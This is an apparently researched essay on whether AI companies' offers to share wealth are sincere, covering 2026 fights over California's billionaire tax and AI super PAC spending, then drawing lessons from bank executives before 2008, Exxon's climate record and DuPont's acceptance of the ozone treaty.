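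### The fight over California's billionaire tax

In November 2026, Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on residents worth more than $1 billion, mostly to replace lost federal money for health care. The tax was not specifically on AI, but the Los Angeles Times' *The millions spent by California billionaires against Prop. 40* (2026) calculated that four people would have owed 40% of an estimated $107 billion: Google's founders Sergey Brin and Larry Page, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Much of their wealth comes from companies central to AI.

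Hong (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley's richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one* that wealthy opponents of California's proposed billionaire tax spent $378.4 million against it and on rival measures, while its supporters raised $33.5 million. Voters rejected the tax by 52.8% to 47.2%. They also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on financial assets unless voters reverse the measure, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*.

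Brin gave $102 million. Ynetnews' *The ‘Avengers’ won* (2026) puts his fortune at about $260 billion, so the tax could have cost him $13 billion, although he had moved to Nevada shortly before the qualifying date. Paying for the entire $378 million campaign himself would have been worthwhile if it raised the chance of defeating the tax by just three percentage points. In Olson's terms, this made the billionaires a privileged group. Only about 30 of the 260 affected billionaires or their spouses paid to oppose the tax, and the rest left the cost to them.

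There were also reasons to oppose the tax besides protecting a fortune. Newsom, the state's main teachers' union and others feared that billionaires would leave and the state would lose their income tax payments. CBS News cites a Stanford study's estimate that the tax would raise only about $30 billion, not the $100 billion its supporters claimed. Daron Acemoglu, who studied why European elites gave up power, supported the tax. Newsom said he wanted a national tax on billionaires instead, but he also endorsed Proposition 42, which leaves California with fewer ways to pay for universal basic capital.

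AI investors were among those who fought the tax, including Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI. Neither Altman nor Amodei is among the leading donors named in press reports. Huang had said he was fine with paying. Zuckerberg said he would stay in California, and Scripps News' *Billionaires spent big to fight California wealth tax. Voters rejected it* reports that he arranged for Meta to help him pay without losing his ownership stake. Altman's proposed yearly tax of 2.5% would take nearly as much from a shareholder in two years as Proposition 40 would have taken in total. If billionaires in general share the views of those who fought Proposition 40, they would strongly oppose his plan too.

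### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence who would write the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Much larger sums went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to a count published two days after the election (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

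The money came mainly from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections.

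The side that favoured stronger rules seems to have spent slightly more. According to CNBC figures cited in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, Leading the Future had spent about $34 million by 20 October, and groups favouring stronger safeguards had spent about $39 million. Elon Musk, who controls the AI company xAI, gave far more than both camps together, $486 million according to the Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026). But he was supporting Republicans in general, so his donations are weak evidence of what he wanted for AI.

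The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* points out that Bores's AI proposals were considerably milder than those OpenAI and Anthropic had floated. OpenAI's president, Brockman, was therefore helping to finance a campaign against a candidate whose proposals went less far than his own company's. This does not prove that OpenAI's paper was insincere, because the fight was mainly about safety rules and Brockman gave as an individual.

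Leading the Future's spending achieved little in the general election, when most Republicans backed by either network lost. In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites a New York Times report that Brockman had backed out of a further $25 million donation in September.

### Sincere offers or a defence against harsher measures

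There is some evidence that Altman is sincere, since he was funding research on basic income and writing about shared ownership years before Sanders demanded half of OpenAI. Amodei has warned publicly that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, which he would be unlikely to emphasise if he only wanted to avoid taxes. Both men may think that people should share in the wealth and that their companies deserve to keep most of it.

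The defensive explanation fits the timing and terms of the recent offers. OpenAI published its paper as AI was becoming a political issue, and when Sanders demanded half the stock, Altman objected to the amount. Free Systems compares the companies' plans to a settlement offer made before negotiations begin. It argues that lasting social bargains came from organised pressure, and that the companies should focus on measuring job losses so that the people affected can negotiate for themselves. But a self-interested offer can be worth accepting if it becomes law, as Britain's 1832 reform did.

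Costly action would be better evidence of a firm's willingness to share wealth than another policy paper. OpenAI could give 2.5% of its shares to an independent public trust now, without waiting for Congress. At a company valuation of $1.4 trillion, those shares would be worth $35 billion. Shareholders would bear the cost, so OpenAI would not have to raise prices or slow research. It therefore could not easily blame competition if it refused. Investors might demand better terms in future, but that probably would not prevent a gift of this size.

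Lobbying for a specific tax bill that would cost the companies money would also help show their motives, especially if they kept at it when Congress seemed unlikely to pass anything harsher. A company that wanted only to head off Sanders would lose interest once he was no longer a threat. Companies would also have reason to support terms that their future managers could not reverse if they truly wanted to share their wealth.

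The public has some bargaining power in the meantime because AI companies need places to build. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. CSIS's *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* (2026) cites an estimate that local resistance blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects in a single quarter of 2025. The paper proposes that companies provide cheap computing power to local schools and businesses as a condition of major federal permits. Governments could also ask for shares as a condition of these permits, and collect them before construction begins.

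## Bank executives before the 2008 crisis

Before 2008, many bank executives stood to lose heavily if their banks failed, yet some took risks that ruined their banks. The people who would pay most if the public took a share of AI companies would also lose most if those companies failed. This gives them a reason to avoid risks that could destroy their firms, but it may not stop all of them from taking such risks.

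American banks had spent years bundling mortgages and selling investors claims on the payments, a business called securitisation. They financed much of it with borrowed money and kept some of the riskiest claims themselves. When house prices fell and borrowers stopped paying, many banks could not absorb the losses. The investment bank Bear Stearns sold itself cheaply to JPMorgan in March 2008, and its larger rival Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy that September.

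Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, held shares that were worth about $931 million at their peak but became almost worthless. James Cayne, who led Bear Stearns until January 2008, received $61 million for shares once worth $963 million. Some commentators concluded that neither man could have understood the danger, because nobody would knowingly gamble away such a fortune.

### What the executives had already taken out

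*The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) compares these losses with what the top five executives at each bank received from bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008. Not counting salaries, they received about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman. The table compares these sums, in 2009 dollars, with the value of the executives' stakes at the start of the period.

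| Executives | Stake at the start ($ million) | Taken out or left in 2008 ($ million) | Difference ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayne (Bear Stearns) | 360 | 388 | 28 |
| Four others at Bear Stearns | 438 | 1,074 | 636 |
| Fuld (Lehman) | 301 | 523 | 222 |
| Four others at Lehman | 300 | 492 | 191 |

Both executive teams came out well ahead, while shareholders who held on lost most of their money. But Cayne barely came out ahead, and he would probably have been richer if he had sold everything in 2000 and bought government bonds. He had sold 2.7 million shares before 2008 and still held 5.7 million when the bank collapsed. The argument that executives had safely cashed out applies much better to his colleagues than to him.

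The boards of both banks cited record profits when they awarded bonuses for 2006, and neither bank took back any of those bonuses when the profits turned into enormous losses. The banks made executives wait five years before selling most of the shares they received as pay. But these executives had served for so long that they had older shares to sell every year, so the current share price always mattered to them.

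Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives did not foresee the collapse, since they kept shares they could have sold in 2007. They argue that the executives had an incentive to accept too high a risk of disaster at some unknown later date, but admit that they cannot show whether this incentive affected any decision.

Suppose a strategy gives an executive a 90% chance of earning $10 million each year and a 10% chance of losing $50 million. He gains $4 million a year on average ($9 million in expected gains minus $5 million in expected losses), so he has an incentive to pursue it. If the bad outcome costs society $10 billion, the strategy costs everyone else an average of $1 billion a year. Although the executive could lose a lot, his loss would equal only half a percent of the damage to society.

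The strategy looks even better to him if he can repeat it. He has a 59% chance of five good years in a row, which would bring him $50 million. If the strategy then failed in the sixth year, he would be no poorer than when he began.

### Banks whose chiefs held more stock

If bad incentives caused the crisis, banks should have done better when their chief executives had more of their own money at stake. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) tested this on 98 American financial firms, mostly banks. At the end of 2006, the typical chief executive held stock and options worth about eight times his annual pay. The paper compared these holdings with each firm's share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, controlling for size and other characteristics.

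Banks did worse when their chief executives had larger dollar stakes in them. If one chief executive gained nearly five times as many dollars as another from a 1% rise in the share price, his bank's return was about 10 percentage points lower. Large cash bonuses and options did not predict worse results once Fahlenbrach and Stulz allowed for other differences between banks. The percentage of the bank that the chief executive owned did not reliably predict its returns either, so the result depends on measuring his stake in dollars.

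The chief executives also kept most of their shares as the crisis approached. In most quarters they sold about 2% of their holdings, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that any of them used financial contracts to protect themselves against a fall in the share price. On average they lost $31.5 million on their shares, although half lost about $5 million or less. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that the chief executives took risks that they mistakenly thought would benefit shareholders.

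Bhagat and Bolton (2011) studied 14 of the largest banks and mostly agreed with Bebchuk and colleagues. They found that the banks' chief executives had sold a lot of stock in the years before the crisis and that their pay was linked to greater risk-taking. They proposed paying executives in stock they could not sell until two to four years after leaving. Under this rule, Cayne and Fuld would have had to keep all of that stock until after the crash.

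Confidence in their banks may also have led some chief executives both to keep more shares and to take more risk. Ho and colleagues (2016), in *CEO Overconfidence and Financial Crisis*, classed chief executives as overconfident if they habitually held options they could have cashed in at a large profit. Their banks relaxed lending standards and borrowed more before the crisis, then suffered more during it. If overconfidence explains why the chief executives with the largest stakes did worst, the size of a leader's stake may partly measure how strongly he believes in what he is doing. A large stake would then not be good evidence that he was careful, though giving a doubtful chief executive more stock would not necessarily make his bank more reckless.

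### Losses passed to the public

The interests of shareholders and the public can also conflict. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets, funded by $97 billion of borrowing and $3 billion of shareholders' money. It considers a strategy with an equal chance of gaining $6 billion and losing $10 billion. The strategy loses $2 billion on average, but shareholders can lose only their $3 billion, so they gain $1.5 billion on average. If it fails, lenders bear the other $7 billion of the loss, unless the government rescues them.

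This was close to the real position of the investment banks. At the end of 2007, Lehman's assets were about 31 times its shareholders' money, so a fall of just over 3% in the value of those assets would have wiped out the shareholders. Lenders normally charge a bank more for taking such risks, but they have less reason to do so if they expect a rescue. Depositors have little need to monitor the risks because the government insures their savings. An executive who serves his shareholders faithfully may therefore take risks that are bad for everyone else.

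The government rescued many of the lenders. The Federal Reserve lent about $29 billion to help JPMorgan buy Bear Stearns, and 54 of the 98 firms that Fahlenbrach and Stulz studied received money from the government's main rescue programme. The Treasury eventually got back more than it had invested in banks, but the public still bore a cost, because private investors would have demanded a much higher return for taking such a risk. Allowing for this, Deborah Lucas estimated in *Measuring the Cost of Bailouts* (2019) that the direct cost of all the American rescues was about $500 billion, most of it from the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

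The damage to the wider economy was far greater. Unemployment reached 10% in 2009, and estimates of lost output reviewed by the US Government Accountability Office ranged from several trillion dollars to more than $10 trillion. Even if Fuld and Cayne had lost everything they ever earned, their losses would have been a tiny fraction of that.

### What insiders did with their own money

*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examines whether people who worked in mortgage securitisation saw the crash coming. People may deny having foreseen a disaster even if they did, so the paper uses property records rather than their own accounts. It tracks the homes bought and sold between 2000 and 2010 by 400 people, mainly mid-level managers in the field, taken from the attendance list of an industry conference in January 2006. If the managers knew that a crash was coming,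 they should at least have avoided buying more property just before it.

Cheng and colleagues compared the managers with 400 financial analysts who covered companies outside homebuilding and with 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. The analysts were a useful comparison because they worked for similar firms and probably also received large bonuses during the boom.

The managers showed no more foresight than the other groups. Between 2004 and 2006, they increased their exposure to housing, especially by buying second homes and moving into more expensive ones. Their property investments did significantly worse than those of the analysts and lawyers. Managers at firms whose shares later performed badly did particularly poorly with their own homes. This fits an honest mistake much better than a plan to sell bad mortgages to others and escape the losses.

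Many of the managers sold homes in 2007–2009 that they had bought during the boom, which suggests they had also overestimated their future incomes. If they had wanted fine houses whatever happened to prices, they would probably have kept them. Cheng and colleagues could not see whether the managers had hedged in other ways, though it was difficult for an individual to bet against house prices. The study also provides little evidence of what the managers thought of the riskiest mortgages, since they were wealthy and did not take out such loans themselves. They could have expected poor families to default and still thought their own holiday homes were good investments.

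Some people judged the market better. In a preliminary version of the study, Cheng and colleagues reported that property lawyers had done better with their own homes than the securitisation managers. Goldman Sachs, which also paid large bonuses, began reducing its exposure to mortgages in December 2006. By contrast, Joseph Cassano, who ran the part of the insurer AIG that guaranteed mortgage investments, told investors in August 2007 that he could hardly imagine losing a single dollar on them. The government had to rescue AIG a year later.

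Some insiders did know that parts of the business were unsound. Lawsuits have uncovered emails in which bankers mocked the mortgage investments they were selling. Anton Valukas, whom the bankruptcy court appointed to examine Lehman's collapse, reported in 2010 that the bank had repeatedly exceeded its own risk limits. He also found that it had used an accounting device to move about $50 billion of assets off its books temporarily before reporting its results in 2008. Lehman's managers may not have expected the bank to go bankrupt, but they evidently knew investors would dislike how much it had borrowed.

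### Why a mistaken belief needs a different remedy

Suppose the bank in the earlier example held back five years of the executive's $10 million bonuses and cancelled them if his strategy failed. Failure would then cost him $100 million instead of $50 million. He would lose $1 million a year on average by continuing, so he would stop. But if he believed the chance of failure was 2% instead of 10%, he would still expect to gain almost $8 million a year, so he would carry on. Caring about the public would not stop him either, because he would underestimate the danger to everyone else too.

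A bank can correct such beliefs only if someone looks for contrary evidence and has the authority to act on it. Regulators now run stress tests, which estimate whether a large bank could survive events such as a steep fall in house prices. A bank can also give its risk managers the power to stop a deal the chief executive wants. These measures may still fail if regulators and risk managers share the general optimism, as many did before 2008.

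Pay and belief can also influence each other. A manager who earns his bonus by selling mortgages has little reason to look for evidence that house prices may fall, and he may sincerely come to believe they won't. Cheng and colleagues note that their results are consistent with this. Changing how he is paid might therefore make him more willing to notice a danger, even if it would not help him judge how large the danger was.

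Making shareholders provide more of a bank's money helps whether the excessive risk-taking comes from selfishness or misjudgment. If shareholders had provided $10 billion of the funding for the bank with $100 billion of assets, instead of $3 billion, they would bear the entire $10 billion loss in the bad outcome. The strategy would then cost them $2 billion on average, so even selfish shareholders would oppose it. If they misjudged the odds and went ahead anyway, the lenders would still lose nothing.

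### Short-term pressure at other companies

Executives may also neglect the future because investors judge them on the next set of results. *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) reports a survey of 401 financial executives, 78% of whom said they would give up some economic value to keep earnings smooth. About 80% said they would cut spending such as research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55% said they would delay a project even if the company lost a little value.

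More executives cited management's reputation (77%) than employees' bonuses (40%) as a reason their company tried to meet earnings targets. One explained, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Many thought investors overreacted so badly to disappointing results that sacrificing a little long-term value was the lesser evil. If they were right, taking back bonuses would not solve the problem, because investors would still punish a company that missed its target.

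Competition may have put similar pressure on banks. In July 2007, Citigroup's chief executive, Charles Prince, said that as long as the music was playing, "you've got to get up and dance". A bank that left the mortgage business early would have lost profits and customers to rivals, and its chief executive might have lost his job before the crisis proved him right.

Survey answers are weak evidence of how much value companies actually lose. Only about one in ten of the executives Graham and colleagues approached responded, and most of those willing to sacrifice value would accept only a small or moderate loss. In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015), John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist compared the actual investment of companies listed on the US stock market with that of private companies of similar size in the same industries. The listed companies invested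 substantially less and responded less to new opportunities. The difference was largest in industries where share prices reacted most strongly to earnings news, as one would expect if investor pressure was the cause.

*Investment Differences between Public and Private Firms* (2021), by Naomi Feldman and colleagues, found the opposite using corporate tax returns, which cover a much more representative set of private companies. Listed companies invested more than private ones, especially in research, and companies shifted their spending towards research after listing. It is therefore unclear whether a private AI company would neglect long-term investment if it listed its shares.

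There is better evidence that the timing of executives' pay affects investment. In *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017), Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen studied what happens when executives' shares vest, which frees the executives to sell them. Companies reduced the growth of their spending on research and equipment in quarters when more of the chief executive's shares vested. Boards had usually set the vesting dates years earlier, so they are unlikely to reflect the investment opportunities available that quarter.

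Tomislav Ladika and Zacharias Sautner (2020) found a similar effect when an accounting change led hundreds of companies to let executives cash in their options sooner. Chief executives then cut investment, reported higher earnings and sold more of their shares. These studies are good evidence that executives sometimes sacrifice investment for the share price, but cutting research for a few quarters is much less serious than ignoring a catastrophe.

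### The case against corporate short-termism

Critics have accused American companies of short-term thinking for decades. Steven Kaplan, in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), points out that if the critics had been right in the 1980s, corporate profits should have suffered by now, yet profits have been close to record levels. Venture capital funds should also have earned exceptional returns by making the long-term investments that listed companies neglected. Kaplan finds that their returns since the late 1990s have not been especially high, which suggests that investors have left few such opportunities unused.

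Investors have also put up with long periods without profit. Amazon listed its shares in 1997 and first made an annual profit in 2003. Tesla listed in 2010 and first made an annual profit in 2020. Shareholders kept both companies going because they expected to own a valuable business later.

In *Missing the Target* (2022), Mark Roe accepts that some companies focus too much on the short term but doubts that this does much harm to the economy as a whole. When an old company pays cash to its shareholders instead of investing it, they can put the money into a newer company with better ideas. He notes that American spending on research has not collapsed, and that investors in the stock market have put very high values on technology companies that spend heavily on it.

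Roe also thinks people often blame short-termism for damage with another cause. A factory that pollutes a river saves money for as long as other people bear the harm, so its owners would gain by polluting even if they planned a century ahead. The same applies to a bank that expects the public to cover its losses. Amazon's investors were patient because they expected the later profits, and they would have had much less reason to wait for benefits that went mainly to strangers.

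### Deferred pay and clawbacks

After the crisis, governments tried to make bankers wait longer for their bonuses. From 2011, European Union rules required banks to hold back at least 40% of the bonuses of staff who took significant risks, and 60% of the largest bonuses, for three years or more. From 2016, banks in Britain had to defer part of senior managers' bonuses for seven years, and could demand repayment for up to ten years in some cases.

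In *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, Anya Kleymenova and Irem Tuna (2021) found that after Britain first regulated bankers' pay, British banks contributed less risk to the financial system compared with banks elsewhere. They also found that more chief executives left voluntarily. But banks faced many other new rules at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from changes in pay.

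The United States did less. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required regulators to restrict bank pay that encouraged excessive risk, but they had not finished the main rule more than a decade later. The act also required listed companies to adopt clawbacks, which recover pay that executives have already received. This requirement took effect only in 2023 and applies when a company has to correct its published accounts. Under this rule, executives can keep their bonuses if their bank reports its profits accurately and then collapses because of bad bets.

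Boards can take back more if they choose to. After Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the bank's board cancelled or recovered about $69 million of former chief executive John Stumpf's pay. But it did this in 2016 and 2017, when the scandal was already public and politicians were furious.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its long-term bonds. Its chief executive, Greg Becker, had sold $3.6 million of shares less than two weeks earlier, under a plan he had arranged in January. The Federal Reserve's review found that the bank had tied senior managers' pay to short-term earnings and share returns without accounting for risk. The government protected every depositor, including those with far more than the insured limit, and charged the cost to other banks.

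Even rules that work can be hard to keep in place. In 2025, British regulators shortened the deferral period for senior bankers' bonuses, partly to help London compete with other financial centres.

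## Fossil fuel companies, CFC makers and known harms

Most people in the mortgage business seem to have missed the danger they were creating, but Exxon's scientists warned their managers about global warming in the 1970s. The company later spent many years casting doubt on it in public. DuPont, the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), also disputed the evidence against its product at first. CFCs were common in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam, and they thin the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. But DuPont came to support an international limit in 1986, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs.

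### What Exxon knew and what it told the public

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) collected all the known temperature projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003. They found 16, in seven internal memos and five scientific papers. Twelve came from models that Exxon's scientists had built or run, usually with academic colleagues.

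Ten of the 16 projections (63%) matched the warming that followed, within the margin of error. Some were high and low versions of the same forecast, and when Supran and colleagues grouped these together, ten of 12 (83%) matched. On average, the projections showed warming of 0.20°C per decade, almost the same as the 0.19°C in university and government models of the time.

Exxon's scientists never suggested there would be no warming. One of them briefed the company's management committee in 1977, and a 1982 briefing that included a forecast circulated widely among managers. Executives may still have had honest doubts about the numbers, since nobody in 1982 could know which forecasts would turn out to be right.

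In public, the company stressed the doubts. A 1988 internal memo recommended that it "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions". In 1999, its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections relied on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the climate would differ between carbon dioxide levels of 450 and 600 parts per million, although Exxon's 1982 forecast had put the difference at 1.3°C.

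Exxon also belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group of oil, coal, car and other companies that operated from 1989 to 2002. The coalition campaigned against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty to limit greenhouse gases. Andrew Revkin reported in *Industry Ignored Its Scientists on Climate* (New York Times, 2009) that the coalition had told politicians and journalists the role of these gases was "not well understood". Its own scientific advisers wrote in a 1995 draft that the basic science "cannot be denied". They also rebutted the main arguments of climate sceptics, but the coalition had them remove that part.

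In response to the 2023 study, Exxon said that people who talk about what "Exxon Knew" are "wrong in their conclusions". It has long argued that its critics present ordinary internal debates as a disinformation campaign, and it points out that its scientists published their research. In 2019 it won a case in which New York's attorney general accused it of misleading investors about the cost of future climate rules. The published papers are a good answer to the charge that Exxon hid its research, but they do not explain why its chief executives described climate science so differently from its scientists.

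Two of the study's three authors have advised plaintiffs who are suing oil companies. Supran and colleagues also received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund, a charity that had announced it would sell its Exxon shares over the company's climate record. Their choice of quotations may reflect these ties, but other researchers can check the projections against the temperature record.

### Why Exxon's owners could ignore the damage

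Short-term thinking does not explain Exxon's conduct well, because oil companies plan fields and refineries that will operate for decades, and the 1982 forecast came out of work for Exxon's corporate planning department. Some companies prepared for warming while their lobbyists disputed it. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Oil braced for global warming while it fought regulations* (2015) that engineers designing a gas project off Nova Scotia in the 1990s allowed for half a metre of sea-level rise due to global warming. Mobil, Shell and Exxon's Canadian affiliate owned the project.

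Like the owners of Roe's polluting factory, oil companies gain because most of the damage falls on other people. In 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage worldwide. Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tonnes, which does about $82 of damage. If a company makes $15 on the barrel, its owners gain from the sale unless they bear more than 18% of that damage. Estimates of the damage vary widely, but the owners' share is tiny under any of them. Much of the harm falls on poor, hot countries and on people who are not yet born.

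Exxon also faced a collective action problem, because other producers would have replaced much of any oil it left in the ground. If that had been the main obstacle, Exxon should have wanted a treaty or tax that applied to every producer. But even a tax on every oil company would have hurt Exxon by reducing demand for oil. Exxon did endorse a carbon tax in 2009. In 2021, however, Greenpeace released a secret recording of an Exxon lobbyist saying that the tax would never pass but gave the company "a talking point". Exxon's chief executive apologised and said the remarks did not represent the company's position.

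### How DuPont came to accept limits

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone there. DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont helped pay for research and promised to stop production if credible evidence showed a significant threat, but meanwhile urged Congress to wait. A company spokesman warned that industries relying on CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

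*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) recounts that consumers cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half before the US government banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978. European governments rejected such a ban, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. Because there were too many factories for the remaining demand, CFC prices in the United States barely kept up with inflation for more than a decade.

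DuPont had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but they were either toxic or more expensive than CFCs, and customers had no reason to pay more. In the early 1980s, new studies predicted less ozone loss and the Reagan administration showed little interest in further rules. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

In 1985, British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Nobody had predicted it, and researchers still disagreed about its cause, but it frightened the public and revived calls for regulation. The following year, two DuPont specialists calculated that continued growth in CFC production would deplete the ozone layer significantly. They also saw that the EPA was considering drastic cuts. In September 1986, DuPont announced that it supported a worldwide limit. It said that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective"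 and that substitutes could be widely available in about five years if companies had an incentive to make them.

DuPont expected to profit from the switch to CFC substitutes. They would cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, and few companies had the skill to make them. Customers could afford them because the chemical accounted for little of a product's price. If a $600 refrigerator contains $1 of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price adds only 1.5% to the cost. But customers would pay more only if governments restricted CFCs. DuPont also wanted to be sure that a treaty would not give its European rivals an advantage, as the aerosol ban had.

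In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve CFC use by 1998. Historians disagree about how much DuPont helped. Smith (1998) writes that it lobbied for a quick and binding agreement. *Du Pont*, a critical history by Greenpeace, describes the company resisting effective controls even after the treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe argue, more convincingly than either, that DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition but accepted the treaty because it expected stricter American rules otherwise.

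On 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, told senators that he stood by the company's 1975 promise but saw no need yet for dramatic cuts in CFCs. Eleven days later, a scientific panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. Before the end of the month, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. An environmental lawyer quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* said the change was late but better than none.

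A DuPont manager later testified that nobody discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. That may be true, but the company had been moving towards substitutes since 1986 and knew that the panel's findings would bring tighter rules. The evidence mattered because it showed DuPont the danger and also convinced the company that governments would act. The new business was less profitable than DuPont had hoped. Electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning, and Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and limited some of the substitutes.

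### Why the ozone treaty held

The US government had strong reasons of its own to support the treaty. Sunstein reports the EPA's estimates of what it would mean for the United States, in 1985 dollars:

| | US benefits ($ billion) | US costs ($ billion) | Ozone loss by 2050 | Ozone loss by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0 | 0 | 15.7% | 50% |
| United States acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 10.4% | 49% |
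| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 1.9% | 1.2% |

Most of the benefits came from preventing skin cancer and cataracts up to 2165. The EPA may have wanted to make the treaty look good, and its low discount rate gave a lot of weight to lives far in the future. But the United States would have lost by acting alone only if the EPA had overstated the benefits of doing so by a factor of at least 65. In Olson's terms, the world's governments were a privileged group, since one member stood to gain by acting alone. A later worldwide estimate, covering only the years to 2060, put the benefits at about $1.1 trillion and the costs at $235 billion, a much lower ratio.

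The United States still needed other countries to join. Its cuts alone would have delayed the damage but prevented hardly any of it by 2100, because poorer countries were using more CFCs every year. Many of these countries had less to gain because their people often had darker skin and so a lower risk of skin cancer. They also pointed out that rich countries had caused the problem. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 rich countries set up a fund to help them pay for substitutes.

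Trade penalties gave countries another reason to join. Members could not buy CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later they could not sell CFCs to them either. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the threat of these penalties was credible because members protected their own industries by carrying it out. In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), he again credits much of the CFC treaty's success to its sanctions and enforcement. Sunstein puts more weight on each country's own costs and benefits, which better explains why the United States led. Barrett's account better explains why countries with less at stake followed.

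Fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated CFC production, which made agreement and monitoring easier. These companies also expected to make the substitutes, so they could stay in business without CFCs. Small producers in developing countries stood to lose more because they could not easily make the substitutes.

Falkner (2005) calls the 1987 agreement a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution, and governments tightened it repeatedly as the evidence and the substitutes improved. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, with more time for developing countries. Every country has since ratified the treaty. In 2018 scientists reported that someone was releasing a banned CFC. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell quickly after the Chinese government acted. The ozone layer over most of the world should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

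### Why limits on greenhouse gases are harder

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty must simultaneously persuade countries to join, make them keep their promises and require deep emissions cuts. In his view, the Kyoto Protocol did none of these. The United States stayed out, and developing countries joined because they did not have to cut emissions. Canada did have to cut its emissions, but by 2005 they were about 30% above its target, and it faced no serious penalty.

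Influential estimates at the time suggested that Kyoto would cost the United States much more than it would gain, even if every member complied. Sunstein does not endorse these figures, and economists who give more weight to future generations have reached different conclusions. Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, thought the global benefits should exceed the costs if countries made the emissions cuts as cheaply as possible. But a treaty that benefits the world can still seem not worth joining to a country whose participation it needs.

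In reply to Sunstein, Magraw (2008) stresses that far more activities cause climate change than cause ozone loss. Almost everyone uses fossil fuels, directly or indirectly, and thousands of companies and many governments sell them. Trade penalties for greenhouse gas emissions are also harder to design. Customs officers can refuse a shipment of CFCs, but two identical steel bars may have caused very different emissions, depending on where the factory got its electricity. The European Union has nevertheless begun to tackle this problem with a border charge on carbon, which has applied to imports such as steel, cement and fertiliser since January 2026.

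Substitutes for fossil fuels have improved greatly, and the cost of solar power fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023. But oil companies have no special advantage in making solar panels or batteries, and Chinese manufacturers sell most of them. DuPont's customers would buy the replacement chemicals from DuPont, but Exxon may permanently lose a customer who switches to an electric car.

### Investors who own the whole market

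Pension funds and index funds often own shares in almost every large company. If an oil company damages farms, insurers and coastal property, the funds lose money on their other holdings. Robert Monks and Nell Minow called such investors "universal owners" in the 1990s. Supporters of the idea think universal owners should restrain companies that cost the rest of the market more than they earn.

Suppose a fund owns 5% of every listed company, and an oil project would earn $1 billion while doing $10 billion of damage. If $2 billion of that damage falls on other listed companies, the fund gains $50 million from the project and loses $100 million, so it should oppose the project. But if only $500 million falls on listed companies and the rest falls on people outside the stock market, the fund gains $25 million overall. Such a fund, known as a universal owner, has an encompassing interest in corporate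 profits, but this is much narrower than an interest in everyone's welfare, and the fund may even gain when companies cut wages.

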